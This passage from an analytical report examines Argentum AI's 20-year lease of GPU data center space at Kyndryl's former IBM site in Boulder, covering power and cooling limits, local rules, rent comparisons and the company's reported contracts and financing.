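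If 10 megawatts is the limit for the whole building, its PUE on the hottest days matters more than its yearly average. A building that averages 1.3 over the year might reach 1.5 on a summer afternoon, when its chillers are working hardest. That would leave 6.7 megawatts for computers, enough for about 3,300 GPUs. Argentum would have to size its cluster for the hottest days or reduce its load when they come.

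### Power density

Whether 5,000 GPUs fit in the building depends mostly on power density. Four B300 servers in one rack draw about 56 kilowatts. The rack covers roughly 8 square feet, so it draws around 7,000 watts per square foot. IBM's North Carolina design averaged at most 150 watts per square foot, although that average included aisles and other open floor.

One 56-kilowatt rack uses the power allowance of about 370 square feet at 150 watts per square foot, or about 860 square feet at 65 watts. A small cluster of racks would draw all the hall's power and leave the floor nearly empty.

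Argentum could spread the servers out instead. At one server per rack and an assumed 30 square feet per rack, including aisles, the 621 servers would cover about 18,600 square feet, or roughly a quarter of the 2008 hall. At four per rack, they would need 156 racks and less than 5,000 square feet, so there is enough floor space in both cases.

Spreading the servers out makes them easier to cool but requires longer network cables, which cost more and can need optical equipment. The added distance matters less for inference than for training, although models too large for one eight-GPU server still benefit from closely spaced racks.

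Electrical distribution could be a bigger obstacle. A common circuit in older American data centers supplies 30 amps at 208 volts, which is about 5 kilowatts of continuous power after the normal safety margin. A 56-kilowatt rack would need 12 of these circuits, plus another 12 for the second power path in a Tier III design. Operators of dense halls usually install higher-current circuits at a higher voltage, often fed by metal power rails above the racks.

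Argentum said the Boulder facility was built for the power density of current GPU systems, but the 2008 hall, as IBM designed it, cannot have been. Either Kyndryl has upgraded part of the site, or Argentum is describing the hall as it will be after a refit. The companies say deployment is under way, which suggests that at least some suitable space is ready.

### Air or liquid cooling

Nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat. Manufacturers sell eight-GPU B300 servers in both air-cooled and liquid-cooled versions, so Kyndryl may not need to install liquid cooling. Argentum has not said which version it is using.

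In an air-cooled server, fans pull cold air across metal fins attached to the chips. At sea level, a 56-kilowatt rack needs roughly 6,600 cubic feet of air a minute (about 3.1 cubic meters a second) if the air warms by 15 degrees Celsius on its way through. Boulder's air is thinner, so fans there must move about a fifth more, or roughly 8,000 cubic feet a minute. A perforated panel in a raised floor typically delivers several hundred cubic feet a minute, so one rack would need a dozen or more panels.

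Based on these numbers, one or two servers per rack would work best if Argentum chooses air cooling. Kyndryl could then enclose the aisles to separate hot and cold air, and add cooling units beside the racks. This is a common upgrade that operators can often make one row at a time.

Liquid cooling allows much denser racks. Coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the GPUs and processors, then passes its heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger. Water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius can remove 56 kilowatts at a flow of only 1.3 liters a second. Fans must still cool the parts without plates, such as some of the memory and power supplies, so a liquid-cooled hall also needs some air cooling.

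IBM put water taps throughout the 2008 hall for water-cooled machines such as its Power 6 systems. Kyndryl may be able to connect new cooling equipment to those pipes, but they are 18 years old and IBM sized them for the computers it expected at the time. Engineers would have to check how much water the pipes can carry and whether its quality suits modern heat exchangers.

When the outside air is cold and dry enough, the hall can chill its water without running the chillers' compressors, which IBM called free cooling. IBM estimated that this made the cooling system 40 percent more efficient than one without the necessary heat exchangers. Free cooling lowers the annual electricity bill, but Kyndryl still needs enough chillers for the warmest days.

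Free cooling of this type generally relies on cooling towers, which evaporate water. Removing all the heat from 10 megawatts of computers by evaporation would take about 105 acre-feet of water a year. Colorado Municipal League's *Research Corner* cites average annual use of one to 40 acre-feet among 14 data centers in Denver and Aurora, and says that one acre-foot supplies two typical homes. Actual use in Boulder should be well below 105 acre-feet because cold air can remove part of the heat without evaporation, but it could still be noticeable for a city's water system.

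### What a refit involves

The size of the refit depends on which hall Argentum uses and what Kyndryl has already replaced there. If Kyndryl has replaced nothing, the refit would affect most of the equipment between the utility's power line and the servers.

Electricity reaches a data center at high voltage, which transformers reduce to a level the building can use. It then passes through switchgear and an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that keeps the computers running until diesel generators start. Distribution equipment then carries it to the racks. Each stage must handle 10 megawatts of IT load, with enough spare equipment for Tier III maintenance, because extra capacity at one stage can't make up for a shortage at another.

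New cooling units near the racks may require larger pipes, which may in turn require larger pumps, chillers and cooling towers.

Weight could also be a problem. The 2008 hall began as an office building, and IBM kept almost all of its shell. IBM must have made the floor strong enough for the racks of that period, but a rack with four GPU servers and cooling equipment can be much heavier. Kyndryl might have to reinforce the raised floor or stand some racks directly on the concrete.

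The age of the hall's equipment matters in a 20-year agreement, even if the hall is suitable today. Any generators, chillers or switchgear left from 2008 would be 38 years old by 2046, and batteries wear out much sooner. Somebody will have to replace most of this equipment during the term, probably while Argentum's servers are running. Argentum will also want to replace the B300s long before the agreement ends, and later chips may need more power per rack or liquid cooling throughout. If a refit only just meets the B300's needs, the hall could need another within a few years.

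### Electricity from Xcel

Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, supplies Boulder. The City of Boulder says it paused plans for its own utility in 2020, after reaching a long-term agreement with Xcel. The IBM campus is already a large Xcel customer, and Xcel gave IBM rebates for the efficient design of the 2008 hall.

Ten megawatts is a substantial load for a city the size of Boulder but not for the state's data center industry. The Colorado Municipal League estimates that average Colorado data centers need 18 to 40 megawatts and that the largest, in Aurora, has a planned capacity of 177. Xcel estimates that a megawatt can power 1,100 typical homes, so the initial phase in Boulder would use as much electricity as 11,000 homes.

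In 2008, IBM promoted its purchase of more than a million kilowatt-hours of wind power a year for the new hall. A ten-megawatt load would use a million kilowatt-hours in a little over four days.

Neither company has said what rate Xcel will charge. Utilities generally bill large customers for both the energy they use and their highest demand in the billing period. GPUs that run day and night spread the demand charge over many kilowatt-hours, which lowers the average price. If the cluster usually runs at half load but occasionally reaches full load, the average price rises. Colorado regulators can also approve new rates several times over the next 20 years, so today's price would be a poor guide to prices over the whole term.

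Xcel has proposed special terms for data centers. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported in April that state regulators had ordered the company to write a tariff, or set of rates and conditions, for new large-load customers. The aim is to make data centers pay the costs they create instead of passing them on to households and other businesses. Xcel expected large-load customers to account for two-thirds of its new demand and to require 950 megawatts of new generation over five years. The Boulder building's 10 megawatts would be about 1 percent of that generation.

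It is unclear whether the tariff would cover Boulder. The Colorado Public Utilities Commission had to approve the proposal before it could take effect. Kyndryl already has a site there and presumably an Xcel account, so Argentum's arrival might not make either company a new customer. But regulators could treat a large increase in power use at an existing site as new load, depending on the final tariff's size threshold and how much power the campus used before.

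If Argentum's computers just replace the power demand of IBM's older systems, Kyndryl may need little new equipment from Xcel. If the building's total demand rises well above its earlier peak, Xcel may first have to upgrade a substation or local lines, which could take longer than the work inside the building.

### Which rules reach an existing building

Local governments in Colorado passed several restrictions on data centers in 2026, including one in Boulder County a week before Argentum announced its deal. Most concern new projects or places outside the city of Boulder.

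| Rule | Where it applies | Effect on the Kyndryl site |
|---|---|---|
| Denver's one-year moratorium | New applications in Denver | None |
| Boulder County's 50-kilowatt limit | Unincorporated parts of the county | Probably none, because the campus appears to be inside the city |
| Xcel's proposed large-load tariff | New large customers, if regulators approve it | Unclear |
| State air permits | Backup generators across Colorado | Likely to matter if Kyndryl adds generators |
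| City building, electrical and energy codes | City of Boulder | Apply to refit work |

Denver's moratorium is the easiest to rule out because Boulder is a separate city in a different county. Bhakta (2026) reported in *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers* that the moratorium stops Denver from accepting or processing new zoning permits and site plans for data centers. Denver also let the operator CoreSite continue with a data center already under construction, but blocked two more buildings on the same campus.

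Boulder County's rule would be a far more serious obstacle if it applied. The county stopped accepting data center applications in June 2026 (Boulder County, *Data Centers and Detention Centers*, 2026). On November 10 the commissioners unanimously replaced the moratorium with a permanent limit of 50 kilowatts of IT power (VandenEinde, *Boulder County Commissioners ban large-scale data centers*, 2026). One rack of four B300 servers would exceed that limit, and Argentum's initial phase is 200 times the limit.

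The limit covers only unincorporated land, according to *DC-26-0003* (2026), Boulder County's official page on the change. Cities such as Boulder and Longmont make their own rules. Whether the limit applies to the campus therefore depends on whether the site is inside the city of Boulder. The postal address doesn't settle this, because the campus is in Gunbarrel, an area northeast of central Boulder that is partly inside the city and partly outside it.

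The IBM building is probably within the city of Boulder's jurisdiction. City-Data's *Gunbarrel*, a relocation guide, says that the commercial part of Gunbarrel, including IBM, belongs to the city, while much of the residential part does not. A City of Boulder fact sheet (2021) describes Gunbarrel as a significant part of the city's industrial land and lists IBM as a major employer there. The city also approved a $100,000 rebate for IBM's 2008 project under a program that covers city permit fees and taxes, which it would have had little reason to do for a building outside its jurisdiction. A parcel map would settle the question.

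If the campus did turn out to be on county land, Kyndryl could still argue that its data center should be allowed to keep operating. Zoning authorities commonly let an existing use continue after they ban new ones, and a data center that has operated since long before the ban would probably qualify. But they often restrict the expansion of such uses, so Kyndryl might have trouble adding power or converting another building for Argentum.

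The refit must meet the building, electrical and energy codes listed in the City of Boulder's development standards. Large electrical changes normally require permits and inspections, so the permit file for 6300 Diagonal Highway may be the best public source on the project's size. It could show which building Kyndryl is upgrading, and perhaps how much new equipment it is installing.

At a PUE of 1.3, a 10-megawatt IT load needs 13 megawatts of backup power. Assuming 2.5-megawatt generators, the building would need six plus at least one spare. IBM's existing generators may cover some or all of this. If Kyndryl has to add more, it will probably need permission from the Colorado Air Pollution Control Division (2026). In January, the division published a notice for a data center operator that wanted to add 19 diesel engines in Douglas County. The proposed permit covered both the new engines and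 the eight already on the site, and the division opened it to public comment.

Baxtel reported in November that the division had accused QTS, another operator, of building data centers in Aurora without these permits. Kyndryl can avoid the same accusation by applying early, but an application could delay full operation even if the servers have already arrived.

Colorado has no statewide policy on data center construction that would help or hinder the Boulder project. Two bills on the subject failed in the legislature in 2026, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Data Centers in Colorado*. One would have imposed controls on the industry's negative effects, and the other would have exempted certified data centers from state sales and use taxes on computers and energy systems for up to 20 years. Without the exemption, each $100 million of servers would normally incur $2.9 million in state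 tax at Colorado's standard rate, before any local tax.

The new restrictions probably make Kyndryl's campus more valuable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust* lists moratoriums in six of the state's 12 most populated counties. A company that wants GPU capacity near Denver has fewer places to build, so a hall that already has a power connection should attract more interest. Kyndryl's freedom to expand is less secure, because the city of Boulder, which the county list doesn't cover, could adopt its own limits at any time in the next 20 years. New rules would be less likely to stop Argentum's existing machines than to prevent Kyndryl from converting another building for the expansion both companies say they want.

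## How the price compares with other data center contracts

A shortage of sites around Denver should let Kyndryl charge a good price. The average rate in the agreement is far above typical asking rents for a tenant of Argentum's size, but part of the difference comes from comparing a 20-year average with first-year rents. Electricity could account for much of the rest, if the price includes it.

### From $630 million to a monthly rate

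Data center landlords usually quote rent in dollars per kilowatt of IT load per month. Argentum would pay an average of $31.5 million a year for 10 megawatts, which is $3.15 million per megawatt per year, or $262.50 per kilowatt per month.

If payments rise by 3 percent a year, as in the earlier example, the opening rate is lower. Payments over 20 years would total 26.87 times the first year's payment ((1.03²⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.03), so the first year's payment would be $23.4 million, or about $195 per kilowatt per month. The rate would reach $343 by the last year.

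If Kyndryl pays for electricity out of the $630 million, the rent is lower still. One kilowatt of IT load running constantly uses 730 kilowatt-hours in an average month, or 949 for the whole building at a PUE of 1.3. The property firm JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (Batson, 2026) lists Colorado's commercial electricity rate as 6 cents a kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the monthly power bill is about $57 per kilowatt of IT load. At the 8 cents assumed earlier, it would be $76.

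| Reading of the agreement | Calculation | Rent per kilowatt per month |
|---|---|---|
| Level payments, electricity extra | $31.5 million ÷ 10,000 ÷ 12 | $262.50 |
| 3 percent annual increases, electricity extra | $23.4 million ÷ 10,000 ÷ 12 | $195 in the first year |
| Level payments, electricity included | $262.50 − $57 | About $206 |
| 3 percent annual increases, electricity included | $195 − $57 | About $138 in the first year |
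| Level payments, electricity extra, 10 megawatts for the whole building | $31.5 million ÷ 7,692 ÷ 12 | $341 |

The last row is the least likely interpretation. It assumes the same PUE of 1.3, which leaves 7,692 kilowatts for the computers. The other four rows still range from $138 to $262.50, a nearly twofold difference.

### What the payments are worth today

A payment due in 2046 is worth much less to Kyndryl than the same payment now. If Kyndryl receives $31.5 million at the end of each year for 20 years, the contract's present value at a 10 percent discount rate is $31.5 million × (1 − 1.1⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.10, or about $268 million. That is 43 percent of the $630 million.

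Payments in the second decade make up half of the $630 million but only about $75 million of the present value. If the payments start lower and rise by 3 percent a year, more of the money arrives later, and the present value drops to $245 million.

The 10 percent rate is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a startup's promise to pay. Some investors have accepted lower rates on AI leases. CBRE's *State of the Market*, another large property firm's survey of the first half of 2026, describes $5.7 billion of bonds sold at a yield of 6.25 percent to build a campus in Indiana, all of it leased to Fluidstack, another neocloud. At that rate, Argentum's level payments would be worth about $354 million. That figure is probably too high, since the bondholders presumably have a claim on the campus as well as on the rent.

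### Asking rents for similar space

Large tenants pay less per kilowatt than small ones. Batson's average for North America at the end of 2025, excluding electricity, was $201 per kilowatt a month for tenants taking between 250 kilowatts and 1 megawatt, $167 for 1 to 5 megawatts, $156 for 5 to 20, and $141 above 20. Tenants below 250 kilowatts paid $334, but that price included electricity.

Argentum's 10 megawatts falls in the $156 band. That figure is a rent at the start of a lease, so the better comparison is with the $195 first-year rate, which is 25 percent higher. The average rate of $262.50 is 68 percent higher, but comparing it with a starting rent is unfair because Batson reports that most new leases include annual increases of 3 percent or more.

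Rents have also risen since Batson's survey. CBRE found that asking rents for 3 to 10 megawatts rose 8.3 percent in the first half of 2026, more than for any other size. Applying that increase to $156 gives about $169, which reduces the difference to 16 percent. This is only an estimate because the two firms use different size bands.

A 20-year lease for 10 megawatts at $169 per kilowatt per month, with 3 percent annual increases, would cost about $545 million. Electricity at a constant 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a PUE of 1.3 would add $137 million, for a total of $682 million. Argentum's $630 million is therefore somewhat expensive if it pays for power separately and somewhat cheap if the price includes power.

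Colorado rents appear to be lower than the national average. DC Hub's *Denver* (2026), a page in an automated data center directory, cites a CBRE asking rate of $155 to $175 for tenants taking 250 to 500 kilowatts in the first half of 2026. According to CBRE's *State of the Market* for the second half of 2025, the average across the country's main data center markets was $195.94 at the end of that year. The 4.3 percent rise that CBRE recorded in early 2026 would bring the average to about $204, and Denver's range is 14 to 24 percent below that.

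There is no published Denver rate for 10 megawatts. If large tenants there got the same discount as in Batson's national figures, they would pay roughly $120 to $136, and Argentum's $195 would be at least 40 percent above the local price. But Denver landlords may not offer that discount. In September 2025, CBRE (2025) counted only two colocation facilities in the area with large amounts of power and space. Scarcity has had this effect in Silicon Valley, where CBRE found that landlords had sharply reduced or ended volume discounts.

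Argentum's first-year rate would be high even for Northern Virginia, the country's largest data center market, where CBRE puts asking rents for 10 megawatts or more at $160 to $185. Boulder would normally be cheaper. But Northern Virginia had only 10.8 megawatts available in mid-2026, slightly more than Argentum's first phase, so few tenants could have rented at those prices.

CBRE's rates are for space with Tier III reliability or the equivalent, so a difference in grade doesn't explain the gap. They are also asking rates. Signed rents may be higher or lower, and landlords seldom publish them.

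### Recent leases for AI hosting

Long leases signed for AI computing are closer in purpose, although all are much larger. The last column assumes 3 percent annual increases in every contract, so that longer leases don't look more expensive just because they include more years of increases.

| Landlord and tenant | Megawatts | Years | Total value | Value per megawatt-year | First-year rate per kilowatt per month |
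|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyndryl and Argentum | 10 | 20 | $630 million | $3.15 million | $195 |
| Applied Digital and an unnamed hyperscaler | 150 | 18 | $5.4 billion | $2.00 million | $128 |
| Applied Digital, Delta Forge 2 site | 210 | 15 | $5.2 billion | $1.65 million | $111 |
| Hut 8 and an unnamed AI developer | About 200 (utility supply) | 18 | $7.2 billion | $2.00 million | $128 |
| Giga Energy and an unnamed AI cloud provider | 60 | 10 | $1 billion | $1.67 million | $121 |
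| Ionic Digital and Nscale | 234 | 10 | $2 billion | $0.85 million | $62 |

Argentum's average rate is 58 percent above the $2 million per megawatt-year in the Applied Digital hyperscaler lease and nearly twice the rate at Delta Forge 2. Adjusting for contract length narrows the gap with the shorter leases. Argentum pays 89 percent more than Giga Energy's tenant on average, but 61 percent more in the first year.

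Applied Digital's figures support the 3 percent assumption. Faisal (2026), in *Applied Digital Signs $5.4 Billion, 18-Year Hyperscaler Lease*, reports that the November lease would bring in roughly $12.7 billion over 33 years if the tenant used every renewal option. Level rent would bring in only $9.9 billion over that period, while rent that rose 3 percent every year, including the renewal years, would bring in $12.7 billion. The lease probably has increases of about that size, and Kyndryl would have had good reason to ask for the same.

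The Hut 8 lease is more expensive per megawatt of IT load than its 200-megawatt capacity suggests. Hut 8 (2026) announced the lease on December 1, two weeks after Argentum's release. The 200 megawatts is utility capacity, so at a PUE of 1.3 only about 154 megawatts would be IT load. The lease would then be worth $2.6 million per megawatt-year, and its first-year rate would be $167 per kilowatt per month. Argentum's rate is only 17 percent above that.

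The Hut 8 price almost certainly excludes electricity. EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026) reports that the company expects its net operating income, which is rent minus the cost of running the property, to average $400 million a year. Over 18 years that is $7.2 billion, the full value of the lease, so Hut 8 expects to bear almost none of the running costs. Using 200 megawatts constantly would cost about $105 million a year even at Colorado's 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the tenant must be paying for power on top of the rent.

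Giga Energy's price includes operations, since the company will develop, own and operate its 60-megawatt Texas campus, according to *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease* (Bacudo, 2026). Power is probably extra, because at the 8 cents per kilowatt-hour that Batson gives for Texas and a PUE of 1.3, electricity would take $76 of the tenant's average monthly payment of $139 per kilowatt, leaving little to pay for a new building.

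Applied Digital's tenants probably pay for their own electricity too, as is usual at that size, but I don't know how much of the day-to-day operation the rent covers. Ionic Digital's rate is very low partly because its lease is triple net. It may also be low because Nscale is paying for much of the equipment in the building, or because the 234 megawatts is the campus's total supply.

Kyndryl's price includes operations but may not include power. If Argentum buys its own, it is paying more than any of these tenants.

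### Why Argentum might pay more

The simplest explanation is that the price includes electricity. Subtracting $57 a month for power brings the first-year rate down to $138, below the national estimate of $169 and close to the larger leases. But landlords usually charge tenants of this size separately for power, according to surveys by JLL and CBRE. Kyndryl might have included it because it is mainly a services company and may have sold Argentum a package.

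If Argentum pays for power separately, that bill could also be hard to reduce. CBRE reports that landlords increasingly require tenants to pay for 60 to 85 percent of their reserved power whether they use it or not. Under such a clause, Argentum would owe about $34 to $48 per kilowatt each month for power even if its servers were idle.

The small size of the site explains some of the gap. In Batson's figures, tenants taking 5 to 20 megawatts pay $15 a month more per kilowatt than those taking over 20. Staffing is one reason. Giga Energy expects 24 permanent jobs at its 60-megawatt Texas campus. At an assumed cost of $150,000 each, they would add $5 a month per kilowatt. The same 24 people would add $30 at a 10-megawatt site. Kyndryl already has staff in Boulder and perhaps other customers to share the cost, so the real difference is probably smaller.

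Refitting costs explain less of the gap than their size suggests, because rents on new buildings already cover the full cost of construction. Recovering an assumed $50 million refit over 20 years at 10 percent would take $5.9 million a year, or $49 per kilowatt per month, an amount equal to most of the gap. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* puts the cost of new construction at $14 million to $16 million per megawatt for the most demanding projects. At $15 million, the equivalent charge is $147 per kilowatt per month. Upgrading an existing hall for a third of that construction cost should let Kyndryl charge less than the landlord of a new building, unless the Boulder hall needs almost everything replaced.

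Applied Digital's hyperscaler lease seems to be priced close to the cost of building. Assuming level payments and a 10 percent discount rate, the lease is worth about $16.4 million per megawatt today, compared with $26.8 million per megawatt for Argentum's payments on the same basis. If Argentum pays for its own electricity and the refit is modest, Kyndryl's margin could be large.

Argentum may have paid that margin to get space quickly. Applied Digital expects to begin delivering its 150 megawatts in the first half of 2028. Giga Energy and Hut 8 are aiming for spring 2027, whereas Argentum said in November 2026 that it was already installing machines.

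A tenant with customers waiting could come out ahead by paying more to start a few months sooner. Paying $195 instead of $169 for the space costs Argentum an extra $3.2 million in the first year. A cluster of 5,000 GPUs, fully rented at the illustrative $3 an hour per GPU, would bring in about $11 million a month, though most of that would go toward the chips and other costs.

This argument depends on how much of the hall is ready. CBRE reports that converting an air-cooled data center to liquid cooling can delay it by more than six months. If Boulder needs that conversion before it can support the full 10 megawatts, it loses much of its advantage over Giga Energy's new campus.

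Argentum's finances probably raised the price as well. Batson says landlords commonly charge early-stage tenants more, though the premium is smaller if a third party guarantees the rent. Steele (2026) reports in *Data center demand exceeds expectations* that construction loans for tenants without strong credit also carry higher interest rates, by about 2 to 3 percentage points. On a $50 million refit, that would add $1 million to $1.5 million a year, or $8 to $13 per kilowatt per month. Kyndryl would want more than this if it also feared having to replace Argentum.

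The other leases don't clearly show that tenants with weaker credit pay more, though. Applied Digital's investment-grade hyperscaler tenant pays about $128 in the first year, compared with $121 for the AI cloud provider renting from Giga Energy. That provider may be a large company or have a guarantor, so this is only weak evidence that Argentum should have got a similar price.

The $630 million might also include capacity beyond the first 10 megawatts. If it covered 15 megawatts for the whole term, the average rate would be $175 per kilowatt per month, and at 20 megawatts it would be $131. But it would be odd to include the price of an expansion without mentioning its size.

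Together, these explanations make the price plausible. If electricity is billed separately, Argentum pays $67 more per kilowatt in the first year than Applied Digital's hyperscaler customer. The size discount and staffing, which overlap, could account for up to $40 of that difference, and higher borrowing costs for about $10 more. A premium for speed could explain the rest. If the price includes electricity, the difference is only about $10, which the size of the site alone could explain.

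### The 20-year term

The 20-year term is longer than those of these leases, which run from 10 to 18 years. Ordinary colocation contracts are much shorter. CBRE puts the average term in Phoenix at seven years.

Developers of new sites want long leases because they borrow heavily to build, and lenders want the rent to continue until the loan is repaid. Kyndryl already has its building, so it needs a 20-year tenant less. It may have wanted time to recover the cost of a refit, or assured income from space it had struggled to fill.

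Argentum gains some protection from rising rents. Batson expects rents to grow by about 7 percent a year through 2030. At that pace, the market rate would rise from $169 to $222 in four years, while Argentum's rate would rise from $195 to $220. Argentum would then pay less than the market for as long as rents kept growing faster than 3 percent a year. Kyndryl would be giving up those larger increases, which is another reason for it to ask for more at the start.

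The risk for Argentum is that the shortage of space ends. If market rents stopped growing in 2030 at $222, Argentum's rate would overtake them the following year and be more than 50 percent higher by the last year of the agreement. A tenant with a seven-year lease could leave or negotiate a lower rent when the lease ended. Argentum could do so only if its contract has an exit clause, or if the 20-year term includes renewal periods that it can decline. Applied Digital excluded renewals from its $5.4 billion headline figure, but Argentum and Kyndryl have not said whether they did the same.

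## Argentum AI's business record, contracts and financing

Argentum has promised to pay Kyndryl until about 2046. Sobko founded the company in 2025, according to *Neocloud firm Argentum AI in talks for $5 billion AI chip financing* (Sriram, 2026). It has already changed its business once. Its reported contracts exceed $12 billion, but nearly every figure comes from Argentum or from unnamed people. None of the reports describes a finished site.

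### From marketplace to neocloud

In September 2025, during its first year, Argentum AI announced a decentralized marketplace where anyone with spare computing power, from a large data center to the owner of a home PC, could rent it out (Argentum AI, 2025). The company didn't originally plan to own GPUs itself. It promised prices up to 85 percent below those of ordinary cloud providers.

*Argentum AI CEO on Building the ‘Airbnb of Compute’*, an interview on the cryptocurrency news site DL News, explains how a job was meant to work. A customer would post a task with its hardware needs, duration and budget, and owners of suitable GPUs would bid for it. The customer's money would go into escrow under a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases payment when set conditions are met. The winning bidder would send performance data while running the job and get paid once the results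 passed the agreed tests. Providers who did poor work could lose a deposit.

The blockchain would also keep a public record of transactions. Holders of the marketplace's tokens could vote on its rules, possibly by quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on the same question costs more than the last. This limits the power of the largest holders.

A marketplace like this is "asset-light" because other people buy the machines, and the company running it takes little risk if they sit idle. It suits small jobs that can run almost anywhere, but is much less suitable for a company that needs hundreds of identical GPUs in one place for a year, which may be why Argentum moved away from the model. At the time of the interview, Sobko was still finishing the auction software and planning pilot jobs, so the marketplace may never have handled much business.

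By April 2026 Argentum had become a broker that found data center space, supplied GPUs and arranged financing for large customers, according to Rafay's (2026) announcement of the software deal. Argentum had also announced plans for its own neocloud. In July theCUBE (2026), an interview program, still described the business as asset-light, but by November Sugue described Argentum as a GPU cloud provider that "finances and operates its own clusters".

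Argentum has therefore been running its own clusters for months at most. In Boulder, it has to pay rent and probably interest even when GPUs sit idle, whereas an idle GPU in its original marketplace would have cost it almost nothing.

### Super Micro and the other backers

Super Micro is Argentum's best-known backer, but neither company appears to have disclosed how much Super Micro has invested. The backing could include shares, credit on server purchases or early access to machines. Super Micro sells equipment Argentum needs, including B300 servers and the larger GB300 racks that ServeTheHome's *Checking out the Supermicro NVIDIA B300 Solutions* describes. Its support is therefore weaker evidence of Argentum's prospects than money from an investor with nothing to sell Argentum. Super Micro could still help in a crisis by waiting for payment or by taking back machines and reselling them.

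The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken led an earlier funding round, before Argentum changed its business. DL News also reported that Sobko had raised more than $200 million from investors including Sequoia Capital and Brookfield, but that total appears to cover his earlier companies rather than Argentum.

Rafay said in a press release that Blackstone, J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs backed the financing of every deployment through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that owns a single project, so that lenders to the project generally have no claim on the parent's other property. The release quotes none of the three firms. Five weeks later, Argentum told Reuters that it was still working with banks to structure large-scale financing. The three firms may have expressed interest or offered terms, but there is no public sign that they had lent anything by then.

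### The reported contracts

In April, SiliconANGLE's *The third leg of AI’s infrastructure race isn’t silicon or power* (2026) put Argentum's closed business at more than $1.5 billion. In May, Kachwala's *Argentum AI signs $2.5 billion data center deal* (2026) covered the agreement with the cloud gaming company Boosteroid and the Polish property company DL Invest. In June, SiliconANGLE's *Beyond the $7.8B in deals* (2026) cited a Barron's report of $7.8 billion in agreements. In July, Sobko gave a total of $10.5 billion in SiliconANGLE's *Argentum targets the capital stack as the missing layer in AI infrastructure* (2026), and by October one of Sriram's unnamed sources put it above $12 billion.

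| Date in 2026 | Amount | Who reported it | Who would pay whom | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | More than $1.5 billion | SiliconANGLE | Presumably customers would pay Argentum | No site named |
| May | About $2.5 billion | Kachwala, from Argentum | Probably Argentum would pay its landlord | A former factory in Poland, not yet converted |
| June | About $7.8 billion | Barron's, via SiliconANGLE | Probably customers would pay Argentum | Apparently the same Polish site |
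| July | More than $10.5 billion | Sobko, in SiliconANGLE | Customers would pay Argentum | No list of sites |
| October | More than $12 billion | One unnamed source, in Sriram | Customers would pay Argentum | No list of sites |

The July and October figures are running totals that probably include the earlier customer contracts, so adding these amounts together would count some contracts twice. The $2.5 billion may also be a cost to Argentum, not income.

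The totals also cover the full length of the contracts. Assuming the contracts last five years on average, $12 billion works out to $2.4 billion a year once every cluster is running. Argentum's current annual revenue is unknown and could be a tiny fraction of that. None of these reports names a customer.

Argentum's "pipeline" is even weaker evidence, because it counts interest from customers who owe nothing. It stood at $50 billion in April, for more than 400,000 GPUs, and $180 billion in July, when Sobko expected it to reach $300 billion by the end of the year.

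### The Polish agreement

The $2.5 billion agreement is the only one of these with a known site and named partners, so it is the best evidence of what Argentum counts as a contract. Yet the partners have described even this agreement in different ways.

Boosteroid's joint press release, *Argentum AI Signs $2.5 Billion, 300MW AI Data Center Agreement*, describes a "long-term framework" under which Argentum will install GPUs in a colocation facility. That makes Argentum the tenant, as in Boulder. A framework can leave firm commitments to later contracts, one for each phase.

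In DL Invest's version, as reported in EuropaProperty's *DL Invest and Boosteroid partner on major European AI infrastructure platform*, the capacity is for an unnamed company, "one of the largest hyperscale customers", and Argentum is the operator. But DL Invest Group's *Q1 Report* (2026) describes the project as being for Argentum, with the data centers operated by a company set up by DL Invest and Boosteroid.

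These accounts are consistent if the joint venture runs the building, Argentum rents it and runs the GPUs, and a large cloud company rents the GPUs. But in October Argentum was seeking debt for this site to finance chips leased to customers without investment-grade ratings, which the largest cloud companies generally have. The site may serve both kinds of customer, or the cloud company may not have made a firm commitment.

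The price doesn't fit the full 300 megawatts very well either. At the $2 million per megawatt-year in Applied Digital's recent lease, $2.5 billion would rent 300 megawatts for only about four years, or the 82 megawatts that DL Invest has secured so far for about 15 years.

The site is a former engine plant in Bielsko-Biała that DL Invest bought from the carmaker Stellantis. Baxtel's *DL Invest* lists the data center as planned, with a first stage of about 50 megawatts of IT load, and dates the demolition and conversion permits to September 2026. Cloud Dosage's *Boosteroid And DL Invest Group Data Centre Plan Expands* reports that Boosteroid has said work is under way, and describes how the project grew from 50 megawatts to 300.

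Oladimeji (2026) reported in *DL Invest Group Sets Out First Location for New Data Center* that DL Invest's chief executive expected in February to finish the project by 2028. In March, DL Invest Group described a larger plan, with a second phase of more than 200 megawatts and an eventual gigawatt that would depend on Poland's electricity grid.

DL Invest needs financing of its own. It had €37 million of cash and €1.17 billion of total assets at the end of March. Fifty megawatts would cost $700 million to $800 million at CBRE's figure of $14 million to $16 million per megawatt for demanding new projects in the United States, though converting an existing plant should be cheaper. DL Invest says it doesn't build until it has permits, financing and tenants for at least 70 percent of a project. It still valued its data center sites as warehouse land in its March accounts, but those predate the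 Argentum agreement, so the valuation is weak evidence about the deal.

Argentum's promise to rent the site may help DL Invest borrow, just as customers' promises are supposed to help Argentum borrow. If the customers withdraw, both loans become harder to get.

### Whether 47,000 GPUs fit in 300 megawatts

The $7.8 billion reported in June covered roughly 47,000 GB300 GPUs and a 300-megawatt data center. At the 1.8 to 2.4 kilowatts per GPU in comparable projects, these GPUs would need 85 to 113 megawatts, at most a little more than a third of the data center's capacity. The full 300 megawatts could run 125,000 GPUs or more.

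The site's eventual size is probably 300 megawatts, with the 47,000 GPUs as an earlier phase. But even at the lower power figure, those GPUs need slightly more than the 82 megawatts now secured in Poland. The first 50 megawatts could run about 21,000 to 28,000 of them.

If the $7.8 billion is rent from customers for these GPUs, it comes to $166,000 per GPU. At that rate, the first stage could bring in only $3.5 billion to $4.6 billion of the total. The rest would depend on later construction and probably a larger power supply.

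### Signing customers first, then borrowing

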